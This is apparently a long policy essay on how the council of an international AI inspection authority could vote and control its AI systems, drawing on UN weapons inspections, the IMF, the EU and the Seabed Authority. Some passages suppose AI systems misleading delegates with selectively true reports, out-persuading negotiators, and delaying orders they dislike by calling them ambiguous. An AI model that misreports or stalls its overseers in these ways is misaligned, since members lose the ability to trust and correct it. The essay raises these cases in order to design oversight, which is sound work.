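Tierney concludes that the inspectors served the Council faithfully and that critics who called them bad agents had mistaken individual states for the principal. After the invasion, an American survey group with thousands of staff found no evidence of banned weapons, which supports his view that the inspectors were competent. Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier described constant pressure on the inspectors, which is consistent with his conclusion if that pressure mostly failed.

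One member did gain an advantage outside the vote. In 1998 and 1999 credible evidence emerged that the United States had sent intelligence officers into Iraq with the UNSCOM inspectors, and that these officers had planted listening devices. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which had different staffing rules. Tierney concedes in a footnote that a study of formal lines of authority cannot capture such conduct. In an AI authority, the comparable danger is that a member could place its own engineers among the people who maintain the systems.

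Heldt et al. later compared 16 UN institutions, one of them at two points in time, using reports from the UN's own inspection unit. Agency slack is difficult to observe, so they inferred it from whether members responded by hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff. Eleven of the 17 cases showed slack. In nine of these, staffing rules favoured the secretariat, and either outside groups had wide access or a vague mandate was combined with authority spread among many departments.

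Their measure has weaknesses. Members also cut budgets for other reasons, as Heldt et al. acknowledge, and one member's anger can be mistaken for the judgment of all. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, admitted Palestine, and the United States stopped paying its contributions. Heldt et al. treat this as a reaction to agency slack, since the US government thought the secretariat had moved policy towards its own preferences. But UNESCO's members had voted for the admission, so one member was punishing the agent for a decision the collective principal had made.

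Member states find it harder to regain control of an international organisation that is divided internally. *Regaining control of errant agents* draws this conclusion from a comparison of the European Commission during the eurozone crisis in 2015 with the World Health Organization (WHO) in the 1990s. Graham (2014), in *International organizations as collective agents*, reached a similar conclusion from the WHO's work on health systems between 1982 and 2008. Members might regain control more easily over a thousand copies of one AI model than over a thousand officials in rival departments, but a fault in the model would be in every copy.

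Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) argue in *Principal control and the risk of agency slack in international organizations* that more control doesn't guarantee less slack. They measured members' control over the administration and the administration's inclination to slack in eight organisations, which include the IMF, the WHO and NATO according to a conference version of the study by Knill. They argue that control may narrow an administration's room for manoeuvre but does not explain how much effort the staff put into getting round it. An AI system would get any such inclination from its training, so whoever may retrain the systems holds a further power that no vote on a particular halt affects.

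### Choosing the order of the votes

On the Saturday when the undeclared training run comes to light, the council can halt the run, send the AI systems to inspect the operator's records, or put a written question to the host government. Its nine members fall into three blocs of three.

Bloc A fears the run. It wants a halt, would settle for an inspection, and considers a question useless. Bloc B refuses to halt anything on suspicion, so it prefers an inspection, then a question, then a halt. Bloc C worries about the secrecy of its own data centres. It prefers a question, but if the council insists on acting, it would rather have a short halt than an inspection in which machines read an operator's files.

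Six members (blocs A and C) therefore prefer a halt to an inspection, six (A and B) prefer an inspection to a question, and six (B and C) prefer a question to a halt. Each bloc ranks the options consistently, but the council's majority preferences form what voting theorists call a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Now suppose the chair puts two options to a first ballot, then puts the winner against the remaining option. If everyone votes honestly, the option held back always wins.

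| First ballot | Held back for the second ballot | Result if members vote honestly | Result if every bloc plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or inspection | Question | Question | Inspection |
| Inspection or question | Halt | Halt | Question |
| Question or halt | Inspection | Inspection | Halt |

Delegates can plan ahead. In the top row, bloc A sees that a halt would lose on the second ballot to a question, the option it wants least. It therefore votes for the inspection on the first ballot, and the inspection wins. Planning ahead changes which option wins under each voting order, but the three orders still produce three different winners. A chair who knows whether the delegates are planning ahead can therefore still pick the winner by choosing the voting order, and the command that reaches the gate carries six genuine signatures either way.

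If three blocs ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or one in eighteen, would produce a cycle. Governments don't choose at random, however. No cycle can arise when all members see the options as points on one scale, from mild to severe, and each prefers whatever is nearest its own position. Bloc C breaks that pattern because it ranks the middle option last.

The protection disappears when proposals differ in several respects, such as the length of a halt and the number of sites to inspect. McKelvey's *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976) treats proposals as points on a map and assumes that each voter prefers points nearer to a personal favourite. Unless the favourites balance around one central point, no proposal can beat all the others under simple majority voting. A chair can then use a series of pairwise votes to move from any proposal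 to any other, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

McKelvey's result assumes that members vote honestly on each pair of options, and that the chair knows their preferences and can keep proposing votes for as long as it takes. No real chair has that much freedom, and delegates notice when a later ballot undoes an earlier one. But an AI system that drafts the options and has read every statement the nine governments ever made might estimate their preferences better than any human chair could.

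A higher threshold can prevent cycles. A cycle among three options takes three winning majorities. If the council requires seven votes, each majority leaves out at most two of the nine members, so together they leave out at most six. At least three members would have to belong to all three majorities, which nobody with a consistent ranking can do. With a threshold of six, each majority can leave out three members, so together they can leave out all nine, and a cycle becomes possible. Requiring seven votes also rules out a cycle among four options. But in the Saturday example, no option would get seven votes against any other, so the council would adopt nothing.

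A chair who controls the drafting has a simpler method, which is to offer only one text. Suppose the sixth vote depends on a member that wants a ten-day halt and dislikes a longer halt as much as one that is shorter by the same number of days. If the only choices are a nineteen-day halt and no halt, the member will vote for nineteen days, because that is nine days from what it wants and no halt is ten days from it.

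Officials can also do this with the help of some member states. *Collusion in International Organizations* (Dijkstra 2017) describes how some states work informally with a like-minded secretariat to get results at the expense of other states. Its cases are NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011 and the European Union's military operation in Chad in 2008. In the authority, the director and two or three delegates might agree on the agenda by telephone an hour before the council meets. Ege (2021), a study of the secretariats of the WHO and the International Labour Organization, mentions a "well-functioning political radar" for sensing how far officials can push.

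The staff may also influence the rules before the authority opens. Duck of Minerva's *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations* reports that organisations which existing international bodies helped to create are less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control than organisations created by states alone. The UN Development Programme and the World Food Programme are examples of the first kind. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the member states should write the council's rules of procedure themselves.

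### Voting on what the systems report

Nine delegates cannot read the logs of several hundred data centres, so they vote on a summary that somebody else has prepared. If a vote is called on a Saturday night, they may have no other information.

The inspectors in Iraq had no right to put proposals to the Security Council. Yet Tierney writes that what they chose to report or withhold had a major influence on the Council's business, and that the substance of their claims affected how states voted. The Council had also linked the end of economic sanctions to a certificate from the inspectors that Iraq had fully complied. Russia and France wanted to trade with Iraq and pressed for sanctions relief. The inspectors never issued the certificate, and no single member could issue one in their place.

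Staff can also influence what members believe is possible. DIIS's *Robust Peacekeeping, UN Bureaucracy and the Primacy of Politics* describes the UN Secretariat as actively trying to shape member states' understanding of what peace operations can and cannot do. This may be proper advice from people who know the work, but a delegate with no other adviser has no way to tell whether it is.

An agent can mislead the council without saying anything false. Suppose the AI systems run ten independent tests on every data centre that looks suspicious. A site with a banned run has an 80% chance of failing each test, and an innocent site has a 20% chance. The systems report that a site "failed the tests on power use and network traffic", which is true. But 62% of innocent sites fail at least two of the ten tests. If the delegates saw all ten results, they would know that the site had passed the other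 eight and was almost certainly innocent, because a guilty site typically fails about eight. A system could produce the same report without malice if it had learned to write short reports, or to report problems and leave out the rest.

The systems might also argue for a particular decision. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Delegates are likely to be harder to sway than donors making a small private decision, because delegates vote on instructions from their capitals, hear other governments argue the opposite, and have to defend the vote at home. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that experienced negotiators could match the systems in argument, especially if the systems could also talk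 to officials in nine capitals separately and give each a different argument. A sensible rule would let the authority's systems report findings and answer questions but not recommend a vote.

Members can also produce their own analysis. Governments with strong interests in UN peacekeeping already pay staff at home to do work that parallels the secretariat's. Because this is expensive, it is done by the states with the most at stake, which gain disproportionate influence over the result. Having their own analysis does not always lead states to vote better. In 2002 the US government had its own intelligence on Iraq, which made some senior officials suspect that Hans Blix, the head of the UN weapons inspectors (UNMOVIC), was not reporting everything, but the inspectors were much nearer the truth about the weapons.

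With AI, even the smallest member state could afford to check the authority's analysis, if each state ran its own model on the raw records. Operators would object, because the records contain trade secrets that a competitor's government might read. The states' models would also have to differ from the authority's. If the authority's systems and a state's model each misread one site in ten, and their errors are independent, both will misread the same site only about once in a hundred. If they share the same underlying model, both could misread the same site close to one time in ten.

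Finally, the analysis delegates get only matters if they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies* reports that environmental assessments drew more attention to environmental issues inside the banks, but that in many cases staff may have done them on a "parallel track", separate from the project's design and the decision on it.

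### Interpreting what the members signed

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq by fifteen votes to none. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligation to disarm, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply, and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". If the inspectors reported obstruction, the Council would meet to consider the situation. The resolution did not specify whether states could then use force without another vote.

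That omission made unanimity possible. France, Russia and China could vote for the text on the understanding that any use of force would need a further decision. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers", but added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without a further resolution, and the British government based its legal case on 1441 read together with the earlier resolutions. Tierney notes that the same states had already disagreed about Resolution 687 of 1991, which London and Washington took as permission to enforce Iraq's disarmament and Paris and Moscow did not.

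The governments with armies in the Gulf decided what Resolution 1441 meant in practice. In the nine-member authority, the AI systems would have to decide such a question themselves, possibly within minutes. Six members might sign an order that imposes "serious restrictions" on an operator that "fails to cooperate fully", because three of them expect it to mean a fine and the other three expect a shutdown. If the operator then hands over 97% of its records, the signatures prove that the order is genuine, but they don't establish whether the missing 3% counts as a failure to cooperate fully.

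Members who dislike the systems' interpretation can correct it, but a correction is a new order and needs six signatures, so any four members can prevent one. Staff or systems therefore need the consent of six states to gain a new power, but the support of only four to keep a broad reading of an existing one. UNSCOM needed the support of only one permanent member, since that member could veto a correction. It set up its own unit to analyse intelligence over the objections of the US representative, and in 1995 it set up another to look for hidden Iraqi activities despite Russian opposition. Neither government could get the Council to reverse the decision it opposed.

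The International Civil Aviation Organization has a vague mandate, but Heldt et al. found no sign of slack there. Its member states were heavily involved in its management, including the appointment of professional staff, which goes well beyond voting on resolutions.

### When the council contradicts itself

Clear orders can also cause trouble if the council votes on its reasons as well as its actions. Suppose it votes separately on whether a state carried out a banned training run, whether such a run warrants shutting down the data centre used, and whether to shut down this one. Each question passes with six votes.

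| | Did the state carry out a banned run? | Do such runs warrant a shutdown? | Shut this data centre down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A (3 members) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B (3 members) | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C (3 members) | No | Yes | No |
| Council | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

Each bloc's position is consistent. Bloc B accepts the evidence but thinks the penalty too harsh, and bloc C accepts the penalty but doubts the evidence. Yet the council's decisions contradict each other, because it has decided that the state did what it is accused of, that such conduct warrants a shutdown, and that there will be no shutdown. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

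If the chair calls a vote only on the action, the data centre stays open. But if members vote only on the two findings and the AI systems draw the conclusion, the systems shut it down against the wishes of six members. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example if the council adopted the general rule on shutdowns three years earlier and now votes only on the finding of fact. If the council signs all three decisions, the systems cannot comply with them all.

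List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. They considered procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, based only on members' views of that proposition. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

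The treaty could exclude some of the propositions from the vote. If the council votes only on actions, it never contradicts itself in this way, but the systems get no reasons to guide them in the next case. If it votes only on findings and rules, the systems get principles they can apply widely, but members must accept shutdowns that most of them oppose. For a power as drastic as closing a data centre, it seems safer to require a vote on the action itself and treat the findings as advice. A seven-vote rule would prevent the contradiction, because at least five members would have to accept both findings, leaving at most four to vote against the shutdown. However, those five votes would also be too few to order the shutdown.

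### What the remedies cost in time

The remedies for these powers all take time. Suppose the undeclared run will finish in three days. Members might need a day to check the evidence with their own analysts and half a day to collect and compare rival drafts. If the systems then find the adopted text unclear and return it, a reply from nine capitals in different time zones could take another half day. That leaves one day, which a government that wants the run to finish can use up simply by asking for more analysis.

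Allowing rival drafts is the easiest remedy. The treaty can let any member propose a text, have the delegates rank all the texts before voting on any, and publish the rankings. If the rankings form a cycle, everyone can see it, and a rule fixed in advance can break it, for instance by choosing the least drastic option. Drawing lots for the voting order would also stop the chair from setting it, though in the Saturday example it would give each of the three responses a one-in-three chance of winning.

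Independent analysis is slower, but it can follow a provisional decision. The council could agree in advance on a standard text for a 72-hour hold, with only the site's name left blank, and sign it when an alarm comes, while analysts work. But if nine out of ten suspicious sites turn out to be innocent, the authority will hold up nine innocent operators for three days each, a total of 27 days of lost computing, for every banned run it catches. Members may find that acceptable if alarms are rare and intolerable if they are weekly. The hold would also give the systems that raise the alarms considerable influence over which operators are held up.

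A system that may send back any order it finds ambiguous can delay orders it would rather not carry out, since almost any order can be read in more than one way. The treaty could allow one question for each order and require the systems to set out the competing readings. If the members do not answer by a deadline, the systems would follow the reading that interferes least with the operator. Letting the director answer for the members would be faster, but it would hand command back to the staff, so that option belongs in the emergency rules.

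Even "interferes least" needs a definition. Bloc C considers a short halt milder than an inspection, and bloc B thinks the opposite. The members would have to agree on how to rank the measures before the first dispute, while none of them knows whose data centre it will concern.

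## Should votes be equal or weighted?

So far each of the nine members has had one vote and one key. The largest member would probably object to that before signing the treaty, since it has the most to lose from a halt. Suppose it hosts 40% of the computing that the authority inspects, five others host 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%, and the remaining three host none. If any six members can order a halt, the six with the least computing, which together host 20%, can stop work in the three that host the other 80%. If votes are proportional to computing and a halt takes two thirds of them, the largest member can block every halt and three members have no votes.

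### Five rules and one test

The simplest rule is one state, one vote, which the UN General Assembly uses. Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others, often according to how much they pay in. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts, typically one of states and one of weighted votes. A council with chambers sorts its members into groups with different interests and lets each group block a decision. A permanent seat guarantees a state a place on a council whose other members rotate, and on the UN Security Council it comes with a veto.

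Suppose the undeclared training run is on the largest member's territory, and that member votes against a halt.

| Rule | What a halt needs | Can the other eight members halt the run? |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 6 of 9 members | Yes, any six of them can |
| Votes weighted by computing | Two thirds of the weighted votes | No, they have only 60% |
| Double majority | 5 of 9 members and two thirds of the weighted votes | No, for the same reason |
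| Chambers | 6 of 9 members, unless two of the three largest hosts object | Yes, unless another large host objects too |
| Permanent seat with a veto | 6 of 9 members, including the largest | No |

Under three of the five rules, the authority cannot act if the country where a large undeclared run is most likely to turn up objects. The threshold matters as much as the type of rule. If a halt required 55% of the weighted votes instead of two thirds, the other eight members could order it with their 60%.

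### Decision costs and exploitation costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) compares voting rules by their decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, plus the useful decisions that never pass because a state holds out. Exploitation costs are what a state loses when the others outvote it. Requiring a larger majority raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. Under unanimity, no state can be outvoted, but very few decisions pass.

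Halting a run might cost companies in the host country $10 million a day and cost a member without data centres nothing. Under equal votes, that member can therefore support a halt on thin evidence. But if the run is dangerous, the harm may reach all nine countries, and weighted votes let the largest member block a halt to avoid the cost, even if the halt would protect the other eight. Both are forms of exploitation, and a higher voting threshold reduces the first but makes the second more likely. An AI authority therefore cannot assume that doing nothing after a failed vote is safe, though a lending bank perhaps can.

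Posner and Sykes consider all the existing systems unsatisfactory and suggest that a new one, quadratic voting, could in theory do better. Each member buys votes, and the price is the square of the number bought: three votes cost 9 units and six cost 36. Because each vote costs more than the last, members stop buying at a point that reflects how much they care. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual to adopt soon. States would also find it easy to cheat. Two allies could buy three votes each for a total of 18 units, half of what one state would pay for six.

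### The case for equality and the case for weight

Poorer states base their case for equal votes on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size or wealth. The treaty that created the International Seabed Authority (2025), which licenses mining of the ocean floor outside national waters, names that principle as the organisation's basis. Developing countries opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a charter that declared all states legally equal and entitled to take part fully in economic decisions. Developing countries' practical complaint was that weights based on wealth let lenders set the conditions borrowers must meet. The complaint would take a different form in an AI authority, because a country without data centres would still bear the risk of a dangerous system built elsewhere,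 and its vote might be its only means of preventing one.

*Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) sets out the case for weighted votes. A typical international decision affects more people in a larger state. Large states that lack extra votes may also take part less, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo what the group decides, so formal decisions cannot depart too far from the underlying balance of power. The paper cites the Kassebaum Amendment of 1985, in which the US Congress capped American payments to the United Nations until members voted on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The UN never introduced such votes, but it began to settle its budget by consensus in committee, which let the largest payers block it.

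Recent American policy points in the same direction. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) describes how President Trump has withdrawn the United States from 66 international bodies but kept it in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and gives the United States a veto over major decisions. This is suggestive at best, because the IMF is also useful to Washington in other ways, such as supporting friendly governments, and it has dropped work on climate and gender that the administration disliked.

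Powerful states accept equal votes when the results bind them to little. *The Decision-Making Process* (1995) argues that voting rules have to fit the kind of decision, so a body that passes recommendations may, or even must, work differently from one that makes law or grants exclusive rights. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), large states expected smaller ones to outvote them in the General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not be binding. They joined the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, partly because members could easily leave. An order to halt a training run is about as binding as an international decision can be, so equal votes would meet much more resistance in an AI authority than in the General Assembly.

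States join bodies in which they have little weight, perhaps partly because they can leave. Britain has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the Netherlands about 1%. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found exit clauses more often in those with weighted or majority voting than in those that require unanimity. They interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states against later changes of policy. An exit clause would protect weak states less in an AI authority, because a state that left would still be exposed to systems trained abroad.

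### What existing organisations chose

In a count of 266 organisations after the Second World War, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Forethought takes these figures from the political scientists Blake and Payton, and describes its overview as a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models. The categories are crude, because organisations often use different rules for different bodies and questions. Development banks and commodity organisations tend to weight votes, most UN agencies do not, and small or security-focused organisations tend to require unanimity. An authority that can halt other countries' AI projects resembles the security organisations more than the banks, so the banks' weighted voting is a weaker precedent.

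The IMF gives each member votes according to its quota, a financial share that depends mainly on the size and openness of its economy, plus a small, equal number of basic votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, and others need 70% or 85%. IMF (2016) lists changes to quotas and sales of gold among the decisions that need 85%, and interest rates on loans among those that need 70%. The United States has roughly 16% of the votes, so no 85% decision can pass without it. No other member has enough votes to block one alone.

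The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the member governments vote on laws, uses a double majority. A law proposed by the European Commission needs the votes of 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half the population and could otherwise block any law by themselves, so the treaty requires a blocking group to include at least four states. Questions of tax and security still require unanimity. Posner writes in *Voting rules in international organizations* that the EU's rules as a whole "defy any simple description".

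Many organisations rarely vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread rise in decisions by consensus. The IMF's board also seldom takes a formal vote, although members presumably bargain with the weights in mind. This practice would be hard to apply to an authority whose AI systems accept only signed orders. The Seabed Authority's treaty defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection, so members can agree by staying silent. The AI systems would instead treat a member's silence as a refusal. Every order would therefore need actual votes, and each member's share of the votes would matter more than it does at the IMF.

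Weighting also weakens one of the gate's protections. With nine equal votes and six needed, two contradictory orders can both be valid only if at least three members sign both. If four members instead hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, with 6 needed, one cheating member can be enough. The member with 4 votes can sign a halt with the member with 3 and a release with the member with 2, and both orders pass.

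### Chambers on the seabed

The Seabed Authority gives each of the 36 members of its Council one vote and protects groups of members through chambers. Four seats go to large consumers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters of those minerals from land, six to developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states, and 18 by region. Consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two groups form a fourth. Members first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, a decision of substance needs two thirds of those voting and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

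Three of the four investors can stop a measure that the other 33 members support. Bräuninger's *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work* at one point gives the number as two, but two against two is a tie, not a majority against, and the paper's own example of a coalition that passes includes only two investors. In effect, the chambers protect three groups of four, because the fourth chamber's veto adds almost nothing. If that chamber has 24 members, a majority is 13, and 13 votes against leave at most 23 of the 36 members in favour, one short of the two thirds a measure needs anyway.

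By contrast, a mining plan recommended by the authority's technical commission is approved unless the Council rejects it, normally within 60 days, by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two investor members can therefore save a plan that every other member wants to reject.

Voting by chambers can produce results that no distribution of weights can. Suppose one coalition contains two of the four consumers, two of the four investors and everyone in the other chambers, while a second contains the other two consumers, the other two investors and everyone in the other chambers. Both pass. If the first coalition then trades one of its consumers for one of the second's investors, each coalition has only one supporter in one of the chambers, and both fail. Under weighted voting, at least one would still pass, because the trade would not change their combined votes.

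Bräuninger also estimated how much the voting rule affects outcomes. He took the positions of 150 states from records of the treaty negotiations in the 1970s and placed them on three scales from 1 to 10, one of them for how far to limit mining. For each of several voting rules, he then calculated the stable outcomes, meaning those that no group with enough votes would replace. The table shows how far the nearest stable outcome lay from the positions of the consumers and of the developing countries' chamber in 1996.

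| Rule for the 36 members | Distance from the consumers | Distance from the developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, 25 needed | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| The actual rule: 24 votes and no chamber opposed | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 votes for each state in the three small chambers, 1 for the rest, 68 of 96 needed | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 24 votes and a majority in favour in every chamber | 0 | 0.1 |

In this model the big consumers gained a good deal from either weights or chambers, and the developing countries lost little. The last rule looks best for everybody, but its range of stable outcomes is about a hundred times as large as the actual rule's, so members could change far fewer existing policies. The data are weak for such a precise result. The positions were more than twenty years old when the Council first met, and where a state had not spoken on an issue, Bräuninger estimated its view from its economy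 and politics.

He expects chambers to work when the important conflicts are visible and durable and each chamber represents one side. An AI authority could have separate chambers for countries that host large data centres, those that supply the chips and those that do neither. It is doubtful whether these divisions would last, since those between chambers shifted even at the International Seabed Authority. There, a state's chamber accounted for 40% of the differences over sharing revenue in the Council of 2000, but 3% a year later, after some seats had changed hands.

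The treaty reserves one consumer seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force in 1994. That state is the United States, which held a seat in the early years as a provisional member but has never ratified the convention. The American government signed the revised agreement of 1994 but the Senate never approved it, so Forethought's explanation that the United States is absent because votes are not weighted is too simple. Bräuninger warned that industrial countries outside the regime might mine as they pleased, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

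### Why a state's votes are not its power

Members who negotiate weights usually argue about percentages of the votes, but a state's influence depends on how often its votes change the result, and the two can differ widely. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a measure of this influence. It is based on every winning coalition, meaning every group of members with enough votes to pass an order. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the order would fail without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

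Take four members, A, B, C and D, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and let an order need 6.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | None |

Suppose A has 4 votes, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1, and an order needs 6 votes to pass. The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without it. A is decisive in this way 5 times, B and C 3 times each, and D once, so A has 42% of the power, B and C 25% each, and D 8%. B has one more vote than C but no more power. If an order needs 7 votes, the counts change to 5, 3, 1 and 1, and C has no more power than D. If it needs all 10, the four members have equal power. A state should therefore know the threshold before it agrees to a weight.

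Under weighted voting, a state can have votes but no power to change the result. This happened to Luxembourg in 1958, when the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, began work with six members. In its Council, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had about forty times as many votes per head as West Germany, but its vote could never decide the result on these proposals. It would have mattered only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. On the few questions that did not start with a Commission proposal, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four countries. Luxembourg could then be decisive only as the fourth country alongside the three large ones.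 When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the Community changed the number of votes for each country and the threshold. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but its power rose because some coalitions now needed its votes to reach the threshold.

The index can also show when one member dominates. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, weights votes by contributions, so Europe has 45.6% and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each. If a simple majority of these votes decided, Europe would be decisive in 62 of the 64 ways the other six could vote, all except the two in which they vote the same way. Each other member would be decisive in 2 of the 64 ways the rest could vote. Europe would therefore have five times the votes of any other member but, by this measure, 31 times the power. ITER avoids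 this on the largest questions, including the budget, new members and the choice of director, by requiring unanimity.

Equal votes can be just as misleading about power. Every member of the UN Security Council has one vote, but because of the veto, a permanent member is decisive in 848 winning coalitions and an elected member in 84.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but some governments nearly always vote together, which makes some coalitions common and others almost impossible. The index is therefore useful for checking whether a treaty gives any member no power or far too much, but it is a poor way to predict who will win next year's votes. A computer can run this check for nine members in less than a second.

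### The square-root rule

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 why giving a country with four times as many people four times the power may give its citizens too much influence. A citizen influences an international vote first by helping to decide what the government wants and then through the government's vote. If voters decide by tossing coins, the chance that 100 other voters tie exactly, which lets one more person settle the matter, is 8%. With 400 other voters, it is 4%. A citizen of a country four times as large is therefore half as likely to be decisive at home.

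The government of a country with four times the population of another needs only twice the voting power in the authority to give its citizens the same influence. In general, power should grow with the square root of population, so a member with 400 million people would have 20 times the power of a member with 1 million, not 400 times. The rule concerns power rather than votes, so a treaty that allocated votes by the square root of population would still have to choose a threshold for passing decisions at which votes and power roughly match. Poland campaigned for square-root votes in the EU in 2007 and lost.

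Prices, wars and scandals move millions of voters in the same direction, so near-ties in large countries are rarer than they would be if each voter tossed a coin, as the square-root rule assumes. If whole countries swing together, a country's fair share of power is closer to proportional to its population. The rule also assumes that governments follow their voters. In an authority that included both democracies and one-party states, it would give the one-party states votes on behalf of citizens who cannot decide how their government uses them. The rule is still attractive as a compromise between one vote per state and votes by population, because it gives something to supporters of each.

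### What the weights of an AI authority should measure

Weighting votes by financial contribution is easiest, because the authority already has the figures, and it encourages members to pay. But control would be cheap for a rich state. If the authority cost $2 billion a year, a member could buy a third of the votes for less than $700 million a year, which some companies spend on a single data centre. A cap on each member's share would prevent this, but members at the cap would lose that incentive to pay more.

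Weighting votes by computing power would give the most say to the states that would lose most from a halt and whose cooperation the authority cannot do without. But a member would gain votes by building more of what the authority exists to limit, and the states under the closest inspection would have the most influence over the inspectors. Someone would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the votes of the host country or the United States. Some essential members would have too little weight. The Netherlands, for example, hosts a small part of the world's computing power, but the Dutch company ASML makes the machines on which all advanced chips depend.

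Population changes slowly, is hard to fake, and reflects who would suffer if something went wrong. Weighting votes by population alone would give India and China enormous power and the countries that make the chips very little, so it probably works only as one half of a double majority.

Use is the least familiar measure for weighting votes, though the satellite consortium Intelsat, founded in 1964, relied on it for decades. Intelsat first gave members votes according to their long-distance telephone traffic, and later according to how much they used its satellites. The United States began with a majority, but important decisions also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For matters such as the budget and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American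 share at 40% regardless of traffic, whereas Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States a majority. An AI authority has no telephone traffic to measure, and its heaviest users would be either the states that request the most inspections or those that receive the most. States could gain votes under the first definition by making more requests, while the second would again favour the large hosts.

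None of these measures is good alone, but in a double majority the two counts can correct each other. The authority might require approval from six of the nine members and 55% of votes weighted by computing, with no member's share above 30%. On the figures used above, the largest member would lose its power to block a halt alone, and the small hosts would need the support of at least one large host to halt the large ones.

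### When the measure moves faster than the votes

In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that moved more than 6% of quota shares, mostly to emerging economies. Before the reform, China had only 3.8% of the votes, according to Kissack (2016), while the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain had 37% between them. The reform needed the acceptance of three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service (2015) put the American share at 16.75%, enough to block it. American law required Congress to authorise the government's consent, which it did only in December 2015. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote. By then 149 members with 94% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017).

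The IMF reform left the United States with its veto, so the delay did not serve to protect it. *Voting Share Reform at the IMF* attributes the delay to Republicans in Congress, so a dispute inside one country was enough to stop a change that nearly every other government wanted. The reform was modest. China's share of the votes rose to about 6%, and developing countries other than Brazil, Russia, India and China lost three percentage points between them. A 2006 revision, which took twelve years of effort, raised China's share from 2.9% to 3.6%, according to the Heinrich Böll Stiftung.

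In 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in all quotas, which leaves the distribution of votes unchanged. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reported that in October 2026 the US Treasury was still working to get the increase through Congress and wanted a new formula before any realignment. Brazil wants the next review to redistribute votes. According to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), redistribution makes no progress because the countries with more power do not want to give it up. China's economy is several times the size of Japan's, but the article notes that Japan's share is still slightly larger.

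Economies change slowly compared with computing. Suppose the authority's fourth-largest host, with 10% of the computing, triples its capacity every year while the others double theirs. After five years, about as long as the IMF reform waited, it has 46% of the computing but still 10% of the votes. Such a member might well stop letting the inspectors in. If the weights instead follow computing automatically, its share of the votes passes one third in the fourth year, and it can then block every order that needs two thirds, although no member voted to give it a veto.

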